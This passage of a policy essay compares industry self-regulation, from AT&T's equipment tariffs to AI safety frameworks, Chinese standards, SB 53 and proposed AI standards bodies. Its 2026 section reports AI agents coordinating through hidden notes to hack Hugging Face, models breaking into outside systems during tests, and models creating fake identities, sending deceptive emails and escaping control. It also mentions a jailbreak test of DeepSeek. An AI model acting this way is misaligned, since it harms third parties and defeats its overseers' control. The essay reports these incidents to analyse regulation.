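A federal appeals court reversed the decision in November 1956. The judges said that a customer could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that nobody outside the conversation would notice either way. They ruled that customers were entitled to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

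AT&T complied as narrowly as it could. Its new tariff still banned any customer's device that connected electrically to the network, and it required proof that other devices were harmless. The FCC let the tariff take effect in 1957.

### Carterfone

In 1959 Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, began selling the Carterfone, which connected a telephone call to a two-way radio. The operator placed an ordinary telephone handset in a cradle, so the device had no wired connection to the network. Carter had sold about 3,500 by the end of 1966. AT&T warned customers that using one broke the tariff. Carter sued under antitrust law, and the courts sent the technical question to the FCC.

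This time the FCC ruled against AT&T. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson (1968) wrote in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* that the device met a need and did not harm the network. The FCC's hearing examiner had agreed about the Carterfone but thought a general ban on outside connecting devices was still wise. The commissioners struck down the whole ban because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. AT&T could still keep out equipment that actually caused harm and could set reasonable standards for the rest.

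The decision also held that the ban had been unlawful from the beginning. The FCC had let it stand for 11 years and had cited it, without questioning it, when people asked what they could attach. Like the SEC before the Nasdaq scandal, the FCC had the legal power to act but didn't until an outsider forced it to.

### The box between a rival and the line

AT&T responded with another tariff, which let customers connect their own equipment, but only through a protective device rented from AT&T. By 1974 there were nearly a hundred kinds of these devices, and by July 1978 about 1.16 million were in use, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*.

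Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a competitor sells an answering machine for $90 and the protective device rents for $2 a month. Over five years the customer pays $120 in rent, more than the price of the machine. AT&T's own equipment didn't need the device. This is an unusually clear case of what Salop and Scheffman call raising rivals' costs, because AT&T both set the extra cost and collected it.

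The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. In *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co.* (1981), Judge Harold Greene of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reviewed the government's evidence, which tended to show that the protective devices were more elaborate than necessary, often arrived late and sometimes didn't work with competitors' products. In 1968, AT&T had considered a certification programme that would let equipment connect directly if it met a published standard. It chose the protective devices instead, and later opposed certification out of concern for its revenue. The evidence also indicated that AT&T had never found empirical support for its claim that the devices were necessary.

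Greene was ruling on AT&T's request to dismiss the case, before the company had finished its defence. The two sides settled in 1982, so his opinion is strong evidence but not a verdict. A jury did reach a verdict in a separate suit by the manufacturer Litton. When Judge Conner later refused Litton an injunction, he noted that the jury had found some of AT&T's past conduct anticompetitive or predatory. He also noted that this conduct was unlikely to recur because certification had replaced the protective devices.

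### A real hazard with two remedies

The FCC had asked the National Academy of Sciences in 1969 to examine the engineering. The Academy's 15-member panel included an executive from AT&T, one from Bell Laboratories and one from an independent telephone company. Most of the others came from computer companies, business users of telephones, research organisations and government.

The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) concluded that uncontrolled connection would harm the network, and that AT&T's limits on signals had a sound technical basis. It also concluded that either AT&T's protective devices or a properly enforced certification programme could prevent the harm. The panel left the choice between them to others because it was an economic and social question. AT&T's involvement might cast doubt on the finding of danger,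 but it makes the finding on certification more convincing, because the company had strong reason to oppose it.

AT&T was sometimes right about a particular product. In 1974 it insisted on a protective device for an answering machine that ran on four batteries, but the FCC assumed that four batteries couldn't hurt anything. The machine turned out to have a design fault that could cause harm in some circumstances. AT&T agreed to supply a protective circuit that the manufacturer would build into every machine, so customers didn't need a separate box.

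State regulators took AT&T's side, partly because they expected local bills to rise if AT&T lost equipment revenue. In April 1973 they published a study of 1,523 problems with customers' own equipment and concluded that this equipment was damaging service. That count is hard to interpret without a comparison to telephone companies' equipment, which also broke down. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies'.

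In October 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme with 112 pages of procedures and specifications. Equipment from any manufacturer could connect directly to the telephone network if it met them. The telephone companies and some states challenged the programme, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld it in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977).

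The specifications guarded against electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the companies' equipment, faults in billing machines, and worse service for people who weren't on the call. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) says the first version drew largely on the telephone companies' internal standards, because few outsiders understood how equipment and the network affected each other. AT&T's engineers therefore kept much of their influence over what the rules required, but the company lost the power to refuse a competitor's product that met them.

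### What happened to safety and the market

The FCC's review describes an equipment market that came to offer cheap telephones from many suppliers and new products such as computer modems. AT&T and its successors once had about 90 per cent of the American market for office switchboards. AT&T's share had fallen to 38 per cent by 1981, according to History of Computer Communications' *Networking*, and No Jitter's *American PBX Systems Suppliers Back on Top* (2008) put the successors' share at about 22 per cent. New technology and the breakup of AT&T contributed to the later decline, but the fall to 38 per cent came before the breakup.

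The network didn't suffer the damage AT&T had predicted. When the FCC held public meetings in 1999 on whether it still needed technical rules for equipment, manufacturers and telephone companies agreed that it did, because bad equipment could still cause harm. The telephone companies had an obvious reason to report any serious trouble from registered equipment, but they asked only to keep the protections. A count of damaged lines before and after registration would be better evidence.

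In January 1990, a fault in AT&T's own switching software disrupted its long-distance service for about nine hours, one of the worst failures of the period.

Competition did cause problems. After the breakup in 1984, customers paid more for local service and reported less satisfaction with its quality. The National Academies' *Competition* warned that opening most telecommunications markets had increased concerns about the network's vulnerability. But these problems came mostly from splitting up the companies that carried calls, so they are a poor reason to forbid customers from buying their own telephones.

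The FCC eventually gave a private council the job of publishing the technical criteria and ended its own direct role in approving equipment, as the Federal Register's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2001) records. Under the FCC's *Technical criteria for terminal equipment* (2018), the council's criteria are presumed valid, but anyone who objects can appeal. The FCC had argued that telephone companies, manufacturers and testing laboratories were now balanced well enough that none would dominate. That argument was plausible in 2001 but would have been absurd in 1968, when AT&T controlled both the network and most of the expertise.

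A frontier AI developer might likewise warn that competitors' models endanger everyone, and it might be right. The regulator would then need to ask what test a competitor's model could pass, and who would run it.

### China's national AI team

In November 2017 China's Ministry of Science and Technology chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, a speech technology company, to build "open innovation platforms" in four fields. Meng and Dai, reporting for the South China Morning Post, called them the country's first national champions in AI. SenseTime, which specialises in computer vision, joined in 2018. By August 2019 there were 15 platforms.

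DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) sets out what the first five got from the title besides prestige.

| Company | Field | Public resources opened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Self-driving vehicles | Places to test them |
| Alibaba | Smart cities | City infrastructure |
| Tencent | Medical imaging | Public medical data |
| iFlytek | Speech | The court system |
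| SenseTime | Computer vision | Surveillance systems |

In return, the companies were supposed to share data and software with smaller businesses and report to the ministry every year. They paid most of the cost themselves. DigiChina argues that the programme was more about helping others build on the companies' tools than about favouring a few companies. But a small firm that builds its product on Baidu's software also has to fit Baidu's formats, which is why DigiChina calls the chosen companies "de facto architects" of standards.

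Some of the programme's rules favoured the companies already in it. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction* (2019) says that each field should in principle have only one platform. The experts who judge new applications can include the people running existing platforms. The ministry makes the final choice and can close a platform that has "a negative effect on society".

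None of this gave the companies anything like AT&T's monopoly. They compete in each other's fields, and newcomers have overtaken some of them. DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023 and was not on the original team, became one of China's leading model developers.

### Companies on the standards committees

In November 2019 SenseTime announced it would lead a group writing China's first national standard for face recognition. Sixth Tone's *27 Companies Drafting China's First National Facial Recognition Standard* (2019) lists Tencent, Ant Financial, Xiaomi and the camera maker Dahua among the members. SenseTime said the technology's spread had led to fraud and poor protection of people's facial data. A spokesperson said nobody had yet decided whether the standard would be binding.

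It isn't clear how SenseTime came to lead the standards working group. *Government Asks SenseTime to Lead Plans for National Facial-Recognition Standards* (Ding, 2019) reported that the government appointed the company, while the South China Morning Post reported that it was elected. Both reports relied on SenseTime's announcement. Reports also disagree about which state committee was in charge. Sixth Tone named the information security committee, but a text republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre in *SenseTime to lead working group on drawing up national facial recognition standards* (2019) named the information technology committee.

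The members knew the technology well, but many also sold it. A month earlier, the United States had put SenseTime and Dahua on a trade blacklist over surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Such a group would probably write good tests of accuracy, but it was less likely to ask whether a school or a shop should be scanning faces at all.

The government later answered part of that question with rules from the police ministry and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Since June 2025, the rules have barred organisations from making face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work as well. An organisation that stores the facial data of 100,000 people must register with the CAC.

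Companies have seats on broader committees too. EqualOcean's *Computing power is productivity* describes a national AI standards sub-committee whose 48 members include Tencent, Huawei, iFlytek, Alibaba Cloud and SenseTime, alongside universities and state institutes. SenseTime says it led more than 30 organisations in writing a national standard for "digital humans", the animated characters some businesses use for customer service. The standard defines what such a product is and how well it should perform, so a company that helps write it can make sure its own product fits.

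TC260, a national cybersecurity standards body guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is the country's most important committee for AI security. Its working groups include technology companies, universities and state laboratories, and its standards list the organisations that drafted them. The government's standards administration then approves and publishes national standards. The state is involved from the start, whereas in Europe private committees draft the standards.

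### What the generative AI rules test

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a company to register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers most chatbots.

The government had published a stricter draft that April. It would have required AI output to be true and accurate, and given companies three months to retrain a model that produced forbidden content. After comments from industry and academics, the final version called for "effective measures" to improve accuracy and dropped the three-month deadline. It also exempted research that companies don't offer to the public. Firms probably had some influence, but the economic ministries that joined in issuing the final rules also wanted China's AI industry to grow.

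In February 2024, TC260 turned the rules into tests in a technical document. A developer must check at least 4,000 items of its training data by hand and find at least 96 per cent acceptable. It must put at least 1,000 test questions to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. The 5 per cent limit stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything.

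These tests are much more specific than anything in ISO/IEC 42001 or the European code of practice, but they mostly measure content. The document lists 31 risks, starting with threats to "core socialist values" such as calls to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination, privacy breaches and the theft of trade secrets. It also tells developers to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these.

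A model can therefore do well on China's tests and still be technically unsafe. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a DeepSeek model with a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around safeguards. The model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. CAISI has an interest in making American models look good, and it ran DeepSeek's downloadable model without the extra filters a public chatbot would have. But anyone else can run the model that way, and registration applies only to services, so it doesn't cover copies on private computers.

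Newer standards go a little further. In April 2025 China issued national standards, effective that November, on generative AI services, training data and the labelling of data by human workers. They are formally voluntary, though a company that wants to register has good reason to follow them. A mandatory standard on marking AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and a voluntary one on the security of AI computing platforms followed in February 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, but it is only guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

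### Where the state overrides the companies

The CAC enforces the content rules seriously. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller developers with questions about politically sensitive subjects. An employee at one company said its model failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the process took months. By the end of March 2025 the CAC had registered 346 services. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2025, it took action against more than 3,500 AI products, some of which had never registered.

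There is much less evidence about technical safety. The CAC publishes the names of registered services but not their test results or the number of applicants it has turned away, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency has ever held back a model because of a dangerous capability. The committees' internal arguments are also mostly secret, so it is hard to know whether the companies asked for the 90 per cent pass mark or would have preferred a lower one.

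China punishes even its national champions, and it can be hard on one because it has others. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant, a member of SenseTime's face recognition group, two days before trading was due to start. The next April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. The fine was 4 per cent of Alibaba's domestic sales in 2019, far more in proportion than the FAA ever fined Boeing.

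The government's power over companies doesn't help people who disagree with the government. Hush-A-Phone was a tiny company facing both AT&T and the FCC, and it won because an independent court overruled the FCC. A Chinese developer whose model the CAC rejects has little hope of a court overruling the CAC, and neither does a citizen who thinks the CAC has approved a dangerous model.

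## AI developers' own safety rules, from the 2023 pledges to the 2026 accord

American AI developers have mostly written their own safety rules, with no agency like China's internet regulator to approve them. In 2023 these rules were broad promises. Most leading developers now have long documents with thresholds and tests, and California can fine the largest developers for breaking their own rules. The federal government still relies on voluntary agreements.

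### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, guard the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other promises covered labelling AI-made images and sound, publishing reports on new models, studying risks to society, and building AI that helps with problems such as cancer.

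The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* presented the pledges as a first step towards binding rules. The companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. But the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company slightly behind the leader had promised little about its next model. The September version instead applied these promises to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

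In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the pledges, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people independently scored every company on every question. They agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Securing weights was one of the more important promises, because a thief who has them can run a model without the developer's safeguards.

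The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight pledges required public reporting, and a company might guard its model weights well but say little about how. Some companies that scored zero do little model-building. The method was also generous in places, giving fourteen companies full marks for labelling AI-made content, many of them because they made no image or audio models. The pledges' design is easier to criticise, since nobody had arranged to check whether companies kept them.

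### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association, in the same month as the first pledges. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on testing models and managing their risks, and its members exchange information about threats and weaknesses. It is the closest thing AI developers have to the nuclear operators' institute, but it doesn't inspect, grade or fine its members.

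The Forum's six members took the top six places in Wang and colleagues' ranking, averaging 74.4 per cent against 40.7 per cent for everyone else. This doesn't show that membership made them more careful, since they included the companies with the largest safety teams and the most to publish, and all six had pledged in the first round. The Forum may well have helped by spreading good methods, but comparing members with non-members can't separate that effect from differences between the companies that chose to join and those that didn't.

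### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do when it finds them. The framework usually sets a threshold, such as a model giving a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model against the threshold. If the model reaches it, the developer must add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security for its weights. Senior managers then decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model.

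Suppose a developer chooses a difficult laboratory task and decides that a model is dangerous if novices using it can complete the task at least 40 per cent of the time. In a trial, they succeed 45 per cent of the time. The developer adds filters and pays experts to try to get around them for two weeks, a period it also chose. If the experts fail, it releases the model.

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies from several continents promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

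Several companies missed the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time and said it would finish within three months, but took about six.

### Stricter safeguards, weaker promises to stop

Developers have since changed their frameworks, and how they apply them, in both directions.

| Date | Developer | Change or decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Looser |
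| May 2025 | Anthropic | Adds stronger safeguards to a model before establishing that it needs them | Stricter |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treats an AI agent as a high biological risk, as a precaution | Stricter |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Stricter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its guarantee not to train a model without adequate safeguards | Looser |
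| September 2026 | OpenAI | Halts the rollout of a new model over safety concerns | Stricter |

Before using its clause on rivals, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall danger. The clause makes some sense, because one developer's restraint protects fewer people once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. But it also gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's safeguards, much as the least careful drillers could hold down the oil industry's standards.

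Anthropic also cited its competitors when it dropped its guarantee. It kept a much narrower promise to delay development in some circumstances and added regular public reports on its models' risks. Outsiders may learn more about Anthropic's models but have less assurance that the company will stop. The old guarantee would have mattered most when competitors were pressing ahead, because a company then has the most to lose by stopping.

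Developers have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety report. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August.

Overall, developers have been fairly willing to add tests and safeguards and less willing to keep a promise that could force them to stop. The best counterexample is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back a finished model, which costs the company money. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "pacing our progress" sometimes means not training a model. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure then, because its models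 had hacked another company that summer.

### Faster than a legislature

The companies' best argument is that their frameworks preceded any comparable law. Anthropic published its framework two years before California passed its AI safety law, and both that law and the EU's code of practice build on the idea of such frameworks. Without the companies' drafts, legislators would have had to invent thresholds and tests for a technology they barely understood.

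Developers can also rewrite a framework in weeks when models change. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered an earlier congressional report on AI policy "rendered obsolete" by technical progress. A law that fixed the tests of 2023 would have become just as outdated.

Speed doesn't justify letting developers judge whether they have passed their own tests, though, since an outside inspector could apply the latest version.

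### California makes the promises binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers may not mislead the public about whether they are complying. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

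Under SB 53, a developer still writes its own rules and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Ziosi (2026) defends this design in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that AI changes so fast that a premature rule could lock in a bad policy, while waiting could leave people exposed. The law uses the companies' expertise, makes them disclose their evidence and lets the state check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

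*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030.

The first dispute came within weeks, over GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to keep a high-risk model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

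Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and had clarified it in the safety report it released with the model. OpenAI also had no definitive test of whether a model could work independently for long, so it relied on substitutes. OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant, but a rule won't constrain a company much if the company can settle the rule's meaning on the day it releases a model.

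The second dispute is harder to attribute to wording. In May OpenAI published a new framework for complying with SB 53, in which it promised to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

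OpenAI assessed both models under its older framework and gave Astra the highest cybersecurity rating, but that framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied with the law.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53's demands as a low floor, since a company need only choose a plan, follow it and be honest about it. But the law gave him something specific to compare with OpenAI's conduct. Under a voluntary framework, OpenAI could have ignored its own tiers without legal risk. A $1 million fine would still be tiny for a company of its size.

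### Models that broke into real systems

The most serious test of the developers' rules came in the summer of 2026, when models from three companies entered outside systems during safety and security evaluations.

OpenAI's case was the worst. Its researchers later traced it to early May, when AI agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared attack methods and divided up the work. In July the agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

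According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier.

Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins of their own. In both cases someone had set up the test environment wrongly and left it connected to the internet. In Meta's case, an outside company, Irregular, made the mistake, and the model changed another firm's systems without authorisation.

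Government testers had trouble too. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. Moving tests from companies to a government or private evaluator doesn't by itself make them safe.

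Developers had designed the frameworks mainly around the decision to release a model, but the models in these incidents did harm before release. Testers often need to remove a model's safeguards to learn what it can do without them. The test environment then has to contain the model, and a developer that sets strict conditions for release may still be careless about containment.

The companies' record on disclosure is better. All three told the public, and OpenAI's researchers explained the attack in detail at a security conference. But voluntary disclosure gave people a poor idea of how common such failures were. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure emerged from an official investigation. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney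 General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that the state had served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state claims that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by supplying mostly public material and heavily edited documents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI's spokesman objected that the suit singled out the company for a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

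The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies. Its title page cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53, although SB 53 seems to cover such violations. The older laws let the state ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 mainly provides for fines.

OpenAI had asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may have been sincere, but it also fits the economists' prediction that firms become more willing to accept rules when a harsher response looks likely.

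### A rulebook most companies couldn't see

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which the government could examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order made the tests of models' hacking abilities classified, along with the threshold for deciding which models counted as advanced.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the White House's AI framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. In early August, officials presented the final version to selected companies at the White House but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reports that industry had sent back edits to the draft and that officials didn't let attendees photograph the final text, so companies that wanted to follow it had to rely largely on memory.

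People who attended gave reporters an outline. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* describes a covered model as one that is closed (its weights are not public), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During a review, the developer's own staff would have limited access to the model. The final version had no process for reporting incidents to the public, although officials completed it only weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

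Smaller companies and those that release their weights worried that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. But excluding open models also spares their makers a review, which could help companies trying to catch up. Both effects are plausible, and it is hard to tell which is larger without the text. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open models that worry officials most.

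There are good reasons to keep some security tests secret, because a published test of hacking ability could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. Those reasons don't justify hiding the definitions and procedures. The White House kept control of the final text, but outsiders can't compare it with the draft to see what the three leading developers changed, so they can't tell whether regulatory capture occurred.

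### The September accord

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the accord with Trump. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, but neither company signed it.

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, first reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea after talking to Speaker Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape it. Meta declined to comment on the reports.

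The one-page text commits each company to four things: internal controls, a team to monitor model safety, an independent auditor and reviews by a board committee. Some companies already did part of this. The original text had no timetable, but in December the companies agreed to these dates with the White House, according to Stan:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
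| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls in place and aim to hold the first board review |

Under the accord, each company writes its own minimum standards, decides whether they are good enough and picks the auditor who checks them. The government has no stated power to reject a weak standard or a friendly auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but there is no penalty for breaking it.

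The companies do face some outside pressure. In October the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, the task force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing.

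Lawsuits are probably the more serious threat. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack as well as California's suit, and Anthropic has warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Companies could also be sued for misleading the public if they falsely claimed to have kept their promises, which gives them a reason to be honest about their standards but also to keep them vague.

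Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". The internal team and board committee could be useful even before that happens, particularly if staff can report problems to directors without going through the managers responsible for releasing the model. The audits are likely to be worth less. Accountants who chose their own reviewers still had to meet professional standards that applied to every firm, whereas an AI auditor may only be able to check whether a company has met its own standard.

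## Proposals for a supervised AI standards body, and the alternatives

The September accord leaves both the standards and the choice of auditor to each company. Several other 2026 proposals would take at least one of those decisions away from the company. Some would set up an industry body under a federal agency, others would rely on private evaluators, and one bill would have the government set the standards and do the testing. Congress hadn't passed any of them by early December.

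### Plans for an industry body

Thomas proposed an SRO for frontier developers in April 2026. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the idea under the name "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives, and the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department might supervise it.

Google wants the FARO to set technical standards eventually. Until then, each developer would follow its own safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check its compliance. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and the developer could plan corrections before the auditors finished their report. The report would go to the FARO in confidence.

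This first stage would add little to the accord beyond a central place to send the reports. Limiting which documents auditors can see protects trade secrets, but it also lets companies keep problems from them more easily. An auditor who read only the safety reports might never have learned how often OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing.

In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a bolder plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A standards body would test the models themselves, with help from federal agencies and the national laboratories. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

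The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. The essay doesn't explain how the body would punish a developer that ignored it.

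That month Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The government had recently imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and had asked OpenAI to change one of its models significantly before release. Both companies called these moves excessive. A permanent body with known rules would be more predictable than interventions like these.

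Bessent's plan would let Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted hacking, help set the standards. This may be its best feature, because banks could lose a lot of money if a weak standard allowed a dangerous model to be released, much as the insurers on the boiler committee stood to lose from weak boilers. But banks that hope to handle the AI companies' share sales might be less demanding. It was unclear who would fund the regulator, what it would test or how much the SEC would do, and the September accord created no such body.

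### Thomas's design

Thomas published the most detailed plan at the end of July. Any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations would have to join the SRO, except foreign companies, which would have to follow its rules but would have no vote. That much computation would take ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, about 116 days. The supervising agency would update the threshold, because members could otherwise change it to suit themselves. Google would let the FARO or a government standards office write the replacement, and Hassabis would leave the definition to the standards body.

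Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. Member companies would elect the industry governors together instead of getting a seat each, which should make it harder for one company to push through a rule that mainly hurts its rivals. The SRO's technical staff would draft the rules. Separate enforcement staff would inspect developers and test their models, including those used only internally. This is an advantage over a check at release, since the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during testing.

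No rule would take effect without the supervising agency's approval. The agency could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. FERC can't write its own standard when NERC's response is inadequate, which helped delay the cold-weather standard.

Companies that sell computing power would pay for the SRO and pass the cost on to their customers. If they sold $500 billion of computing a year, a 0.1 per cent charge would raise $500 million. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, so the SRO could hire 500 of them if it bought nothing else.

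Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the SRO to sign off on tests. Officers could then lose their licence for approving a dangerous model, but if they refused to approve it, they could take the licence to another employer. A similar licence would have helped Boeing's approving engineers.

| Plan | Writes the rules | Approves them | Tests | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
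| Google | Each developer at first, later the FARO | Supervising agency can veto | Auditors hired by developers | FARO, by means not specified |
| Hassabis | Standards body | Federal oversight, not specified | Standards body with federal agencies | Not specified |
| Bessent | AI companies and Wall Street, jointly | Unclear, though the body reports to the SEC | Unclear | Unclear |
| Thomas | SRO staff | SRO board, then the agency | SRO enforcement staff | SRO for lighter penalties, agency for major ones |

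### A board that its members could capture

An AI SRO might have only a dozen members, all of them much richer than most of the groups that would want stricter rules. Thomas relies mainly on a majority of independent governors to stop the members from taking over. But a new independent governor would need the support of most of the industry governors as well as most of the independent ones. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but companies could use this rule to keep out anyone likely to be hard on them.

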